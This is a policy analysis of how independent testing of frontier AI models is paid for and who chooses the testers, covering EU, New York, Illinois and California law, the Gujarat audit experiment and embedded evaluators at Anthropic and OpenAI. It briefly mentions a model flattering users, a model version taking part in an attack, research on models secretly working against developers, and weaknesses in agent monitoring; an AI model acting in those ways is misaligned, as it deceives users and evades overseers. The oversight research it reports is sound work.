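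Few developers are likely to pay this fee. Most high-risk systems, including a program that ranks job applicants, need only be assessed by their developer. Among the systems that the Office supervises, the outside assessment applies mainly to biometric ones, such as face recognition, whose developers can usually avoid it by following the EU's official technical standards. The fee can't pay for a test of the claim about biological weapons, because it covers assessments of systems and that claim is about a model.

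A developer whose system passes pays the full fee, and one whose system fails will probably pay again when it reapplies. Since nobody can legally sell such a system without the assessment, the Office's budget doesn't limit how many systems the notified bodies test. But the fee covers only the assessment the developer applied for, and Article 75 provides no fee for another test if the Office becomes suspicious of the system a year after it goes on sale.

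The AI Act helps small firms by requiring assessment fees to take account of a company's size. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that an outside assessment would cost roughly €17,000 to €23,000 per system, which most start-ups could afford. Setting up the quality management system that the Act also requires would cost €193,000 to €330,000. A discount on the assessment fee therefore removes only a small part of the cost of compliance. It also leaves the notified body, a private business, with less money for the same work unless it charges larger customers more.

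### All large developers share a levy

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the Department of Financial Services' costs in administering the law, including indirect costs. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the act doesn't specify the basis for the proportion. The department could divide the cost by each company's revenue or number of models, or split it equally. It has experience with such calculations because it already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, but a formula designed for banks may not suit AI developers.

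Illinois will have a similar levy from 2027. Under the Senate-passed text, each developer's share is based on the state agency's estimated costs for the year, plus any deficit from earlier years. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will therefore pay both its own auditor and part of the costs of the agency that receives the auditor's report.

Under a levy, a developer pays the same whether it passes a test, fails one or is never tested. This should make a regulator more willing to test, because it can spread the cost of an extra test across all the developers that pay the levy. The Illinois rule on deficits helps further, since an agency that spends more than expected can recover the difference the next year. The rule also gives the agency little reason to look for a cheaper tester.

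The New York levy may not pay for many tests, though, because the act gives DIGIT no express power to test a model. DIGIT could argue that hiring an expert to check a suspicious report is part of administering the law. The Attorney General would find it harder to charge a lawsuit to the levy, because the act lets only the department assess developers for its expenses. The Attorney General's office, which sues over false claims, will probably have to pay for expert tests from its own budget.

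Developers below the revenue threshold pay nothing in either state, though their models could be just as dangerous as those of larger developers. If DIGIT or the Illinois agency examined one of these models, larger competitors would pay for the examination.

### The public pays

The public appears to pay for the AI Office's evaluations of general-purpose models. Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't let the Office bill the provider for its own work or that of its outside experts. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts, funded from the EU budget and worth about €9 million in total, to help the Office assess risks from these models, including biological and cyber risks.

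The provider still pays its own costs, including the days its engineers may spend setting up the evaluators' access and answering questions. Article 92 doesn't specify who pays for the evaluators' computing power. If they run the model on the provider's computers, the provider will presumably pay, at least at first.

Another method is the yearly fee that the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. The fee is capped at 0.05% of each provider's worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee for model providers. A fee with the same cap would exempt any AI developer that makes no profit, even one with billions in revenue.

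Under public funding, a developer pays no testing fee whether it passes or fails. This is the best arrangement for small developers, but it makes the regulator ration its tests. Testing three releases a year from each of five developers would cost $7.5 million a year at $500,000 a test. An office that can't afford this will concentrate on the claims that look most suspicious, and may never test a developer that lies convincingly.

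### The developer pays only if it fails

Under Article 15 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks, a member state may also let its authorities reclaim all the costs of a non-compliance case, including testing, from the company that broke the rules. The AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems and treats them as products, so a national authority with this power could recover its costs from the maker of a faulty recruitment program.

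The power exists only where a member state has chosen to grant it, and a developer that passes the test owes nothing. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, because the AI Act extends the regulation only to AI systems. The AI Office probably can't use the power even for the systems it supervises, since Article 15 allows member states to authorize only their own authorities.

If a national authority tests ten recruitment programs for €50,000 each and two fail, it spends €500,000 and recovers the €100,000 it spent testing those two. The remaining €400,000 comes from the public budget. The authority can save money by testing only programs it expects to fail, but random checks find violations that nobody suspected. It also has a reason to fail a borderline program, because it recovers €50,000 for each failure. The right to appeal to a court reduces that risk.

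An honest start-up pays no more under this arrangement than under public funding, while a dishonest developer pays for the test as well as the penalty. Recovering testing costs can save taxpayers money, but it can't make up for a low penalty. If California could recover a $400,000 testing bill on top of its $1 million maximum penalty, the $1.4 million total would still be far too small to deter a false claim worth $50 million.

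### A fund or a donor pays

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the testers. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could provide the first money, and philanthropists could add to it.

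Every contributor to the fund would pay regardless of its test results, as under a levy. The fund could order tests that no public authority has the money for. But membership would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a result could leave, and the fund couldn't force anyone to hand over a model. A law could solve both problems, though the fund would then be hard to distinguish from New York's levy.

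Charging a percentage of capital spending suits small developers, since a company that invests $200 million would contribute only $100,000. But capital spending, which covers purchases such as data centers and chips, is a poor measure of AI development. A developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company could train a leading model and pay very little, while the cloud company paid a great deal. The total cost of training and running models would be a fairer basis, although the fund would have to check each company's figures.

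Donors already pay for some outside assessments. METR relies on donations and, as Wijk and colleagues explain, took no payment from OpenAI for its assessment. When donors pay, a developer that passes owes nothing, and a small developer can get a test it couldn't otherwise afford. But donors can change their priorities, and few want to fund the same routine test for every release. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic funding too unpredictable and too small to support a large testing system.

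### Payment in kind

A developer can also contribute computing power, access or its engineers' time. Under its standard policy, METR doesn't accept money for such assessments but can accept free credits. OpenAI also raised the usual limits on how fast the researchers could use its models and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Without that help, they couldn't have done the work however much money they had, because only OpenAI had the records.

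Free credits probably cost a developer less than their face value. A $400,000 price for credits includes the developer's profit margin, and the developer may have spare computing power overnight to run the test. If a small developer has no spare capacity, the same test could slow the service for paying customers.

When a test relies on gifts from the developer, the developer decides how large it will be. OpenAI first invited the METR team for two days. It invited them back twice, and on the last visit gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts because they had reported gaps in the earlier data. OpenAI was generous, but a less cooperative developer could have ended the test after the second day. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) also notes that the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the attack, in which a version of that model had taken part. OpenAI's free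 credits make its own models the cheapest ones for researchers to use in such an investigation.

Free access can also make a tester careless about costs. In March a METR researcher accidentally exposed a key to the organization's account, and intruders used $600,000 worth of credits before anyone caught them, according to The Stack. METR said it hadn't noticed the usage because it had free access to the models. It would probably have found the problem sooner if it had received a monthly bill.

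A law that requires outside tests should therefore specify what the developer must supply. The Commission can already set a minimum speed of access for its evaluators. Illinois requires access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for an audit, but a developer could argue that this covers documents and not $400,000 worth of free computing.

### Voluntary audits in Washington and California

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to have an independent outside auditor, among other measures. They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord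 on Thursday*.

Each company will almost certainly pay its own auditor. The White House used the word "hire", and neither its announcement nor the accord's published terms mention federal money or a shared fund. The government won't choose the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and requires no single testing method.

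The Illinois rules on payment don't apply to these contracts. The accord's published terms don't prohibit a company from paying a bonus for a favorable report or hiring an auditor that owns its shares. A company could avoid these conflicts of interest by signing a contract now that meets the Illinois standard, which would also prepare it for 2028.

The deadline could make auditors expensive, because six large companies are looking for the same scarce expertise in the same month. An auditor could meet the deadline by signing a contract in December and doing most of the work in 2027, so the announcement of a new auditor won't be evidence that anyone has tested a model.

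The accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so missing the deadline carries no penalty of its own. But The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that the signatories said they were committed to these audits whether or not the law required them. If a company falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, a state attorney general could sue under consumer protection law.

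California has also chosen a voluntary system. Governor Newsom signed Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, SB 813, this fall. McNerney's office describes it as a flexible framework for independent organizations that assess AI models. The state must start certifying these organizations by January 2028. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to TNW, SB 813 leaves open who pays for the computing power used in testing. Because developers don't have to use the system, those that want a certified assessment will presumably have to pay for it.

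### One bill, split three ways

How an authority divides the cost of testing can matter more to a small developer than the total. In the table, an authority spends $4 million a year testing four developers, $1 million on each. It could split the cost equally, split it in proportion to revenue, or charge only a developer that fails its test. In this example, only developer C fails.

| Who pays | Yearly revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By fault |
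|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $30 billion | $1 million | $2.4 million | Nothing |
| Developer B | $15 billion | $1 million | $1.2 million | Nothing |
| Developer C | $4.4 billion | $1 million | $352,000 | $1 million |
| Developer D | $600 million | $1 million | $48,000 | Nothing |
| The public | | Nothing | Nothing | $3 million |

With equal shares, D pays about 0.17% of its revenue and A pays about 0.003%, so the burden on D is 50 times heavier. If the bill is split in proportion to revenue, each pays 0.008%. If New York's department interprets "pro rata" as equal shares, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million will go from paying nothing to paying as much as A.

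The formula also affects who has reason to object to an extra test. If the authority tests A again for another $1 million, each of the four developers pays $250,000 under equal shares, so D has a reason to complain about tests of its largest competitor. Under the revenue formula, A pays $600,000 and D pays $12,000, so D has less reason to object.

Charging by fault leaves the public with three quarters of the bill. The authority could make C pay for all four tests, but the extra $3 million would be unrelated to C's violation, and C would pay less if B also failed that year. Article 15 avoids this by limiting recovery to the costs of the case in which the authority found a violation.

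### Should the company that creates the risk pay?

The argument for charging developers resembles the argument for charging polluters. The developer earns the revenue from a model, while strangers bear much of the risk that it will help someone make a weapon. The model's price should therefore include the cost of checking it. Taxpayers who never use a chatbot have little reason to subsidize those checks, and the large developers can easily afford them. The whole $4 million bill is about 0.013% of A's yearly revenue.

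Charging a developer for its own test can also make the test cheaper. A company that pays by the day will want to give the testers clear records and a working copy of the model on the first morning. If the public pays, the company loses nothing by taking three weeks to find a document, and may even gain from the delay.

Training a frontier model costs so much that a test adds little, which weakens the usual objection that testing fees keep new companies out of the market. The objection is based on a test costing about the same for a large developer as for a small one, so established companies might even welcome an expensive requirement that their rivals can't afford. If training costs $1 million for every 10^24 operations, a model at the American threshold of 10^26 operations costs $100 million to train, and a $1 million test adds 1%. At the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, the same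 test adds 10%. The objection is therefore much stronger in Europe, where the model rules have no revenue threshold.

The best way to help small companies with the cost of testing is to lower their fee without weakening the test. American drug law does this. The Food and Drug Administration charges about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year to review a new drug that needs clinical data, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The company still has to show that the drug is safe and effective. A start-up with a dangerous model should have to pass the same biological test as everyone else, with larger developers or the public covering the cost it doesn't pay.

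A more serious worry is that a regulator will come to depend on the companies that fund it. If A pays 60% of the testing budget, officials may hesitate to anger A. The danger is greatest when a company can take its fees to another regulator. New York's levy avoids that problem because a large developer has to pay it as long as it operates a frontier model in the state, and it would make no sense for a company of A's size to leave New York to escape a $2.4 million bill.

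A large developer could still challenge its bill in court. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees under the Digital Services Act, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the European Commission's fee decisions because the Commission had set out the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in place temporarily so the Commission could correct the mistake. New York could reduce this risk by publishing a clear formula before it sends its first bills.

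A publicly funded regulator is open to pressure too. A legislature can cut the budget of an office that upsets a large employer, and AI companies can lobby for the cut. A compulsory levy is probably safer if the law sets the formula in advance and the regulator's income doesn't depend on what its tests find. In Illinois, the emergency management agency collects the levy, but the Senate-passed text sends penalties for false claims to a fund connected with the Attorney General, so the agency gains nothing when a developer fails a test.

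## Does it matter who pays and chooses the tester?

A developer can influence a test by paying for it, choosing who carries it out, or controlling what the tester publishes. A law can remove one of these powers and leave the others. When the European Commission assigns a notified body to a high-risk system, the developer pays for the test but doesn't choose the tester. In Illinois a developer will choose and pay its auditor but will have to publish a redacted copy of the report. METR took no fee from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but it could investigate only because OpenAI invited it.

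Paying the tester, choosing the tester and controlling publication could each let a developer spoil a test of the claim about biological weapons. A developer that pays can offer more work next year to a tester who is easy to satisfy. If it chooses the tester, it can avoid experts known for persistent questioning. If it controls publication, it can hire the most persistent expert available for a fixed fee and still keep a bad result secret.

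### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the tester comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit with readings of their air and water pollution. The plants choose and pay the private firms that do most of these audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement for two years with the state regulator's help.

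The sample was all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was usually too little to cover the cost of taking the readings. Engineers from independent colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund based auditors' pay on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

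Repeat measurements in the old system showed that the audits were unreliable. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. For particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of their particulate readings just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Many auditors had evidently made up readings that were low enough to pass but close enough to the limit to be believable.

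The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so better auditors probably don't explain the drop.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings to limit the effect of extreme values, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those values were genuine.

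Only the dirtiest plants improved under honest audits, probably because they expected serious punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. An honest auditor in Illinois may achieve less, since the developer risks only a $1 million penalty for a first violation.

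The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment of testers, central payment and repeat checks, because every plant in the new system received all three. Testing every combination of these and the accuracy bonus would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small to compare reliably.

Reported pollution in the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. But the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in that system at the same time, so another change at that point could have caused the jump.

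Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on one another. An auditor could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Checks are a weak incentive if plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment doesn't help if the fee is too low to pay for a real test. So a government that only moved payment for AI tests to a central fund couldn't count on getting the Gujarat results.

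### Bond ratings and factory audits

Bond ratings come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. The rating agency Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P continued to charge investors until 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of 797 bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. Before S&P switched, it gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

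Comparing ratings of the same bond makes it unlikely that safer bonds explain the result. But an issuer that pays can threaten to take its business elsewhere, so the switch may also have given issuers some power to choose their rater.

Published standards don't always prevent leniency. Griffin and Tang studied 916 collateralized debt obligations, securities built from bundles of loans and bonds, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). Before April 2007, about 91% of those rated AAA, the top grade, met only the rating agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down. The study didn't compare ways of paying, so it can't show that fees caused this. It does show why an authority should check both that a tester had a pass mark and that the tester applied it.

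Factory inspections give similar results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when its customer did, and also when the same auditor had visited the factory before. Who paid was not random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have run better factories. Still, the repeat-visit result suggests that familiarity can affect an audit even when the auditor has no money at stake.

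### Few testers and few clients

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for several hundred plants. Frontier AI has only a few capable testers and about as many large developers. This makes it harder for a tester to report honestly, because losing one developer as a client could mean losing much of its income.

Suppose a tester has N clients, each worth the same profit, and a client leaves whenever it gets an unfavorable report. If the tester reports honestly on a bad model, it keeps N − 1 clients. If it falsely approves the model, a repeat check exposes it with probability q, and it then loses its licence and all its clients. On average it keeps (1 − q)N. Honesty pays if

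N − 1 > (1 − q)N, or qN > 1.

If an authority catches 20% of false approvals, a tester needs more than five clients for honesty to be more profitable than lying. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so the tester would have to work for all of them. With two clients, honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. A tester with one client loses it by being honest, so lying is more profitable unless exposure is certain.

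If a regulator assigns the testers, an honest tester keeps all N clients, so even a small chance of exposure makes lying unprofitable. Assignment and repeat checks therefore work better together than either does alone. The calculation leaves out professional pride and bribery, and it applies poorly to nonprofits that take no fees.

Duflo and colleagues note that auditors have better incentives in a concentrated market, where each has a valuable reputation to protect, but add that recent American history suggests concentration alone is not enough. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex fields where an auditor must first learn a client's books. That advice suits AI testing, because a tester may need weeks to understand a developer's systems.

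Repeat checks are also harder for AI models than for factories. Two engineers using the same equipment on the same chimney should get similar readings, but two experts can get very different answers from the same model. A second tester should first repeat the original questions to see whether the reported results are real, then ask harder ones to see whether the test was too easy.

### Licensed private verifiers

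Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and governments would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

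The case for this is that legislators know less about the technology than developers do and can't revise their rules fast enough. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), traces several American proposals to ideas of this kind. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal officials. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but wouldn't fully protect it.

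The essay objects that developers would select and pay the organizations that certify them. A verifier that loses customers by being strict has a reason to relax its standards. Competition among verifiers, which is meant to improve their methods, could reward leniency instead.

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the verifiers. That works if the government can see failures, which is difficult when disasters are rare. If lax verification raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% a year, there is still a 95% chance of no catastrophe in five years. A verifier could build a successful business before any problem appeared in its record. The government would therefore have to repeat some of the tests itself, or hire someone else to, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Licensing could then work, but the government would need more expertise of its own than supporters of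 licensing hope.

### California's two laws

SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, do not require developers to get an audit. But AB 1405 regulates anyone who conducts a "covered" audit, meaning one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may do this work in California, according to Mondaq. An audit of whether a developer followed its frontier AI framework would probably be a covered audit.

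AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must describe the limits of each audit in their report and keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

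SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks and disclose funding that bears on their independence. An earlier version would have protected developers from liability if they met an approved organization's standards. Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. Supporters can therefore present the law as rewarding careful developers without giving them immunity.

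The weakness of both laws is that developers still choose and pay their auditors. An ordinary audit fee can't count as a disqualifying interest, because then nobody could be paid to audit. Gujarat's old system also had good written rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Auditors still made false reports on a large scale because hardly anyone checked their readings.

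In a lawsuit, however, the victim's lawyers have a reason to check the audit. They can hire their own expert to challenge a lenient one, with ten years of records to examine. This safeguard works only after someone is harmed and sues, so it does little about a false claim that nobody has yet relied on.

Newsom seems to want more than these laws provide. His executive order of 18 September brought several deadlines forward by about a year, and the state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Such checks would be much closer to testing compliance claims than a voluntary audit with no fixed scope.

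### Testers assigned by the regulator

The Gujarat results strongly support taking the choice of tester away from developers. A regulator could keep a list of qualified testers and draw one at random for each major release, with the tester's fixed fee funded by a levy on developers. Testers would then gain no extra work from a reputation for leniency. In Gujarat, the whole package cost about $1,300 a plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, by the researchers' tentative estimate.

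Legislators have seldom accepted the idea. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new structured securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the proposal, and the commission never created the board. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

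The main difficulty with choosing testers at random in AI is that few organizations can do the work. If only four can run a biological test, and two have recently worked for the developer, only two remain in the draw. A random draw could also assign a biological claim to a team without biological expertise. A regulator that handles the draw badly, or favors testers who never cause trouble, would replace the developer's bias with its own.

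These problems are reasons to adjust the draw more than to abandon it. The regulator could keep a separate list for each kind of test and assign a team for two or three years. It could let the developer reject one name, with published reasons, to deal with genuine conflicts of interest. If the fee were guaranteed, more organizations might learn the work, lengthening the lists.

### Compulsory insurance

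The essay from AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers stake their own money on their assessments of how risky a model is. The developer would still pay, and would presumably still choose its insurer. But an insurer that approved a dangerous model would lose money if the model caused harm.

Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion and the true chance of a full payout is 2% a year. If a lenient test leads the insurer to estimate that chance at 0.5%, it might charge about $5 million a year, plus a margin, for a risk that costs it $20 million a year on average. The insurer therefore has a good reason to hire a strict tester, while a verifier that earns only a fee faces no comparable loss.

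This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. If an attack does $100 billion in damage, an insurer with a $1 billion limit pays 1% of it and has no financial reason to worry about the rest. Insurers also lack the past claims they would need to estimate the risk. And they care about payouts, which don't depend only on whether a developer's safety claim was true. If nobody could prove that a model had helped an attacker, the insurer might owe nothing even though the safety claim was false.

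Supporters could point to nuclear power, where American law provides for very large losses. Each reactor operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance per site, and all the operators share the losses above that, up to roughly $16 billion in total. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But the United States also has a nuclear regulator with its own inspectors. Insurance could help put a price on moderate risks from AI, but a public authority would still have to check claims about the worst ones.

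### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

While legislators debate these schemes, Anthropic and OpenAI have brought testers they chose into their companies. METR, the best-known of these testers, can afford to work without a fee, so payment is not the main problem with it. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, according to the August entry in its *Updates*.

The companies and their testers have argued mostly about publication. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to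 rivals. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

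Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore block the outside expert best placed to contradict a claim about biological weapons from publishing. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

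Anthropic also requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Another of its evaluators, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. Accenture is too big to depend on one partner, but the partnership still gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

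OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analyzing the inner workings of models in training.

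These terms give OpenAI considerable control. In many cases it approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

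Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This helps assessors who already know whom to ask, but it is less useful for finding a problem that only an unlisted employee knows about.

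| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR takes no fee | METR takes no fee; no reported figure for the others |
| Talking to staff | Broadly as colleagues do, outside a few protected subjects | Limited; Apollo works from an approved list |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
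| Length | No reported end date | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce, with a further eight planned |
| Right to end it early | Not reported | Not reported |

The right to end an agreement early may matter less than the right not to renew it. METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement on a second, broader assessment, but OpenAI could still prevent it by not agreeing on its scope. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss those examiners because it dislikes their report, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR.

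Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work resembles contracting. The work may well make the models safer, but an authority shouldn't treat it as an independent check.

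Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If a team at OpenAI skipped a biological test that the company's framework required, these assessors might learn of it only by accident. The yearly audits in Illinois will cover compliance with such commitments.

Still, testers who work by invitation publish unwelcome results. In March, METR reported new weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents, and in October it reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's. These reports are good evidence that METR, which has its own money and a reputation for rigor, will publish such results. They are weaker evidence about a commercial auditor with two clients, and no evidence about assessments that a developer refused to allow.

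One proposal could make the shortage of clients worse. To protect trade secrets, the companies and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. If the ban covered whole organizations, a commercial tester would have only one client, and an honest but unfavorable report could cost it all its income. METR's arrangement at Anthropic protects secrets in a less restrictive way, by having the embedded team keep its work from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

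## When does a change to a released model require new claims and new tests?

An independent tester can examine a model only as it is during the test, and developers keep changing their models after release. A claim about biological weapons that was accurate in January may describe a version that is no longer sold by June. The laws therefore require a new report, a new assessment or new duties after some changes, but they differ widely on which changes count.

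### How a released model changes

| Change | Example | Does it alter the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Rewarding the model for solving new coding problems | Yes |
| New system instructions | Rewriting the hidden text that tells a chatbot how to behave | No |
| New tools | Letting the model search the web or run code | No |
| Altered safety filters | Blocking more questions about pathogens | No, if the filter is a separate program |
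| More computation per answer | Letting the model reason for ten minutes instead of one | No |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | A drug company training the model on its laboratory notes | Yes, or it adds a small set of extra weights |

A model can become much more capable while its weights stay the same. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques that developers apply after the main training, such as tools and better prompting. Most improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Where a technique needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

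Small updates can also go wrong in ways the developer's tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The results of the company's usual pre-release checks had looked good.

Changes that don't alter the weights may matter most for the claim about biological weapons. A model that can't recall a laboratory method might find it with a search tool, and a model given ten minutes to reason instead of one might correct a mistake it would otherwise have made.

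### California and New York let the developer decide

California and New York require a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but neither law defines the phrase. Each large developer must explain in its frontier AI framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. It could base that decision on the amount of added training, the results of capability tests, or whether the model has a new version number.

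A developer must follow the definition it publishes, but if that definition counts only added training as a change, the developer never has to report a new tool. New York's requirement to describe the method "in detail" makes a vague definition riskier there, though it doesn't clearly rule out one that is precise but too narrow.

New York could fix this without a new statute. The policy analyst Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the RAISE Act gives regulators direct power to make rules. Regulators could perhaps use it to set a minimum definition of substantial modification, for example by requiring every framework to cover new tools. California leaves such changes to its legislature, and the state's yearly review of definitions doesn't have to cover substantial modifications.

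A new report doesn't always require a new test. Gluck points out that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. A developer whose framework calls for biological tests only on entirely new models might therefore publish a report on a modified version without new biological results.

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to write a framework, so a court would have to decide what "substantially modified" means for them. A court may never decide this, since the civil penalties don't apply to these companies.

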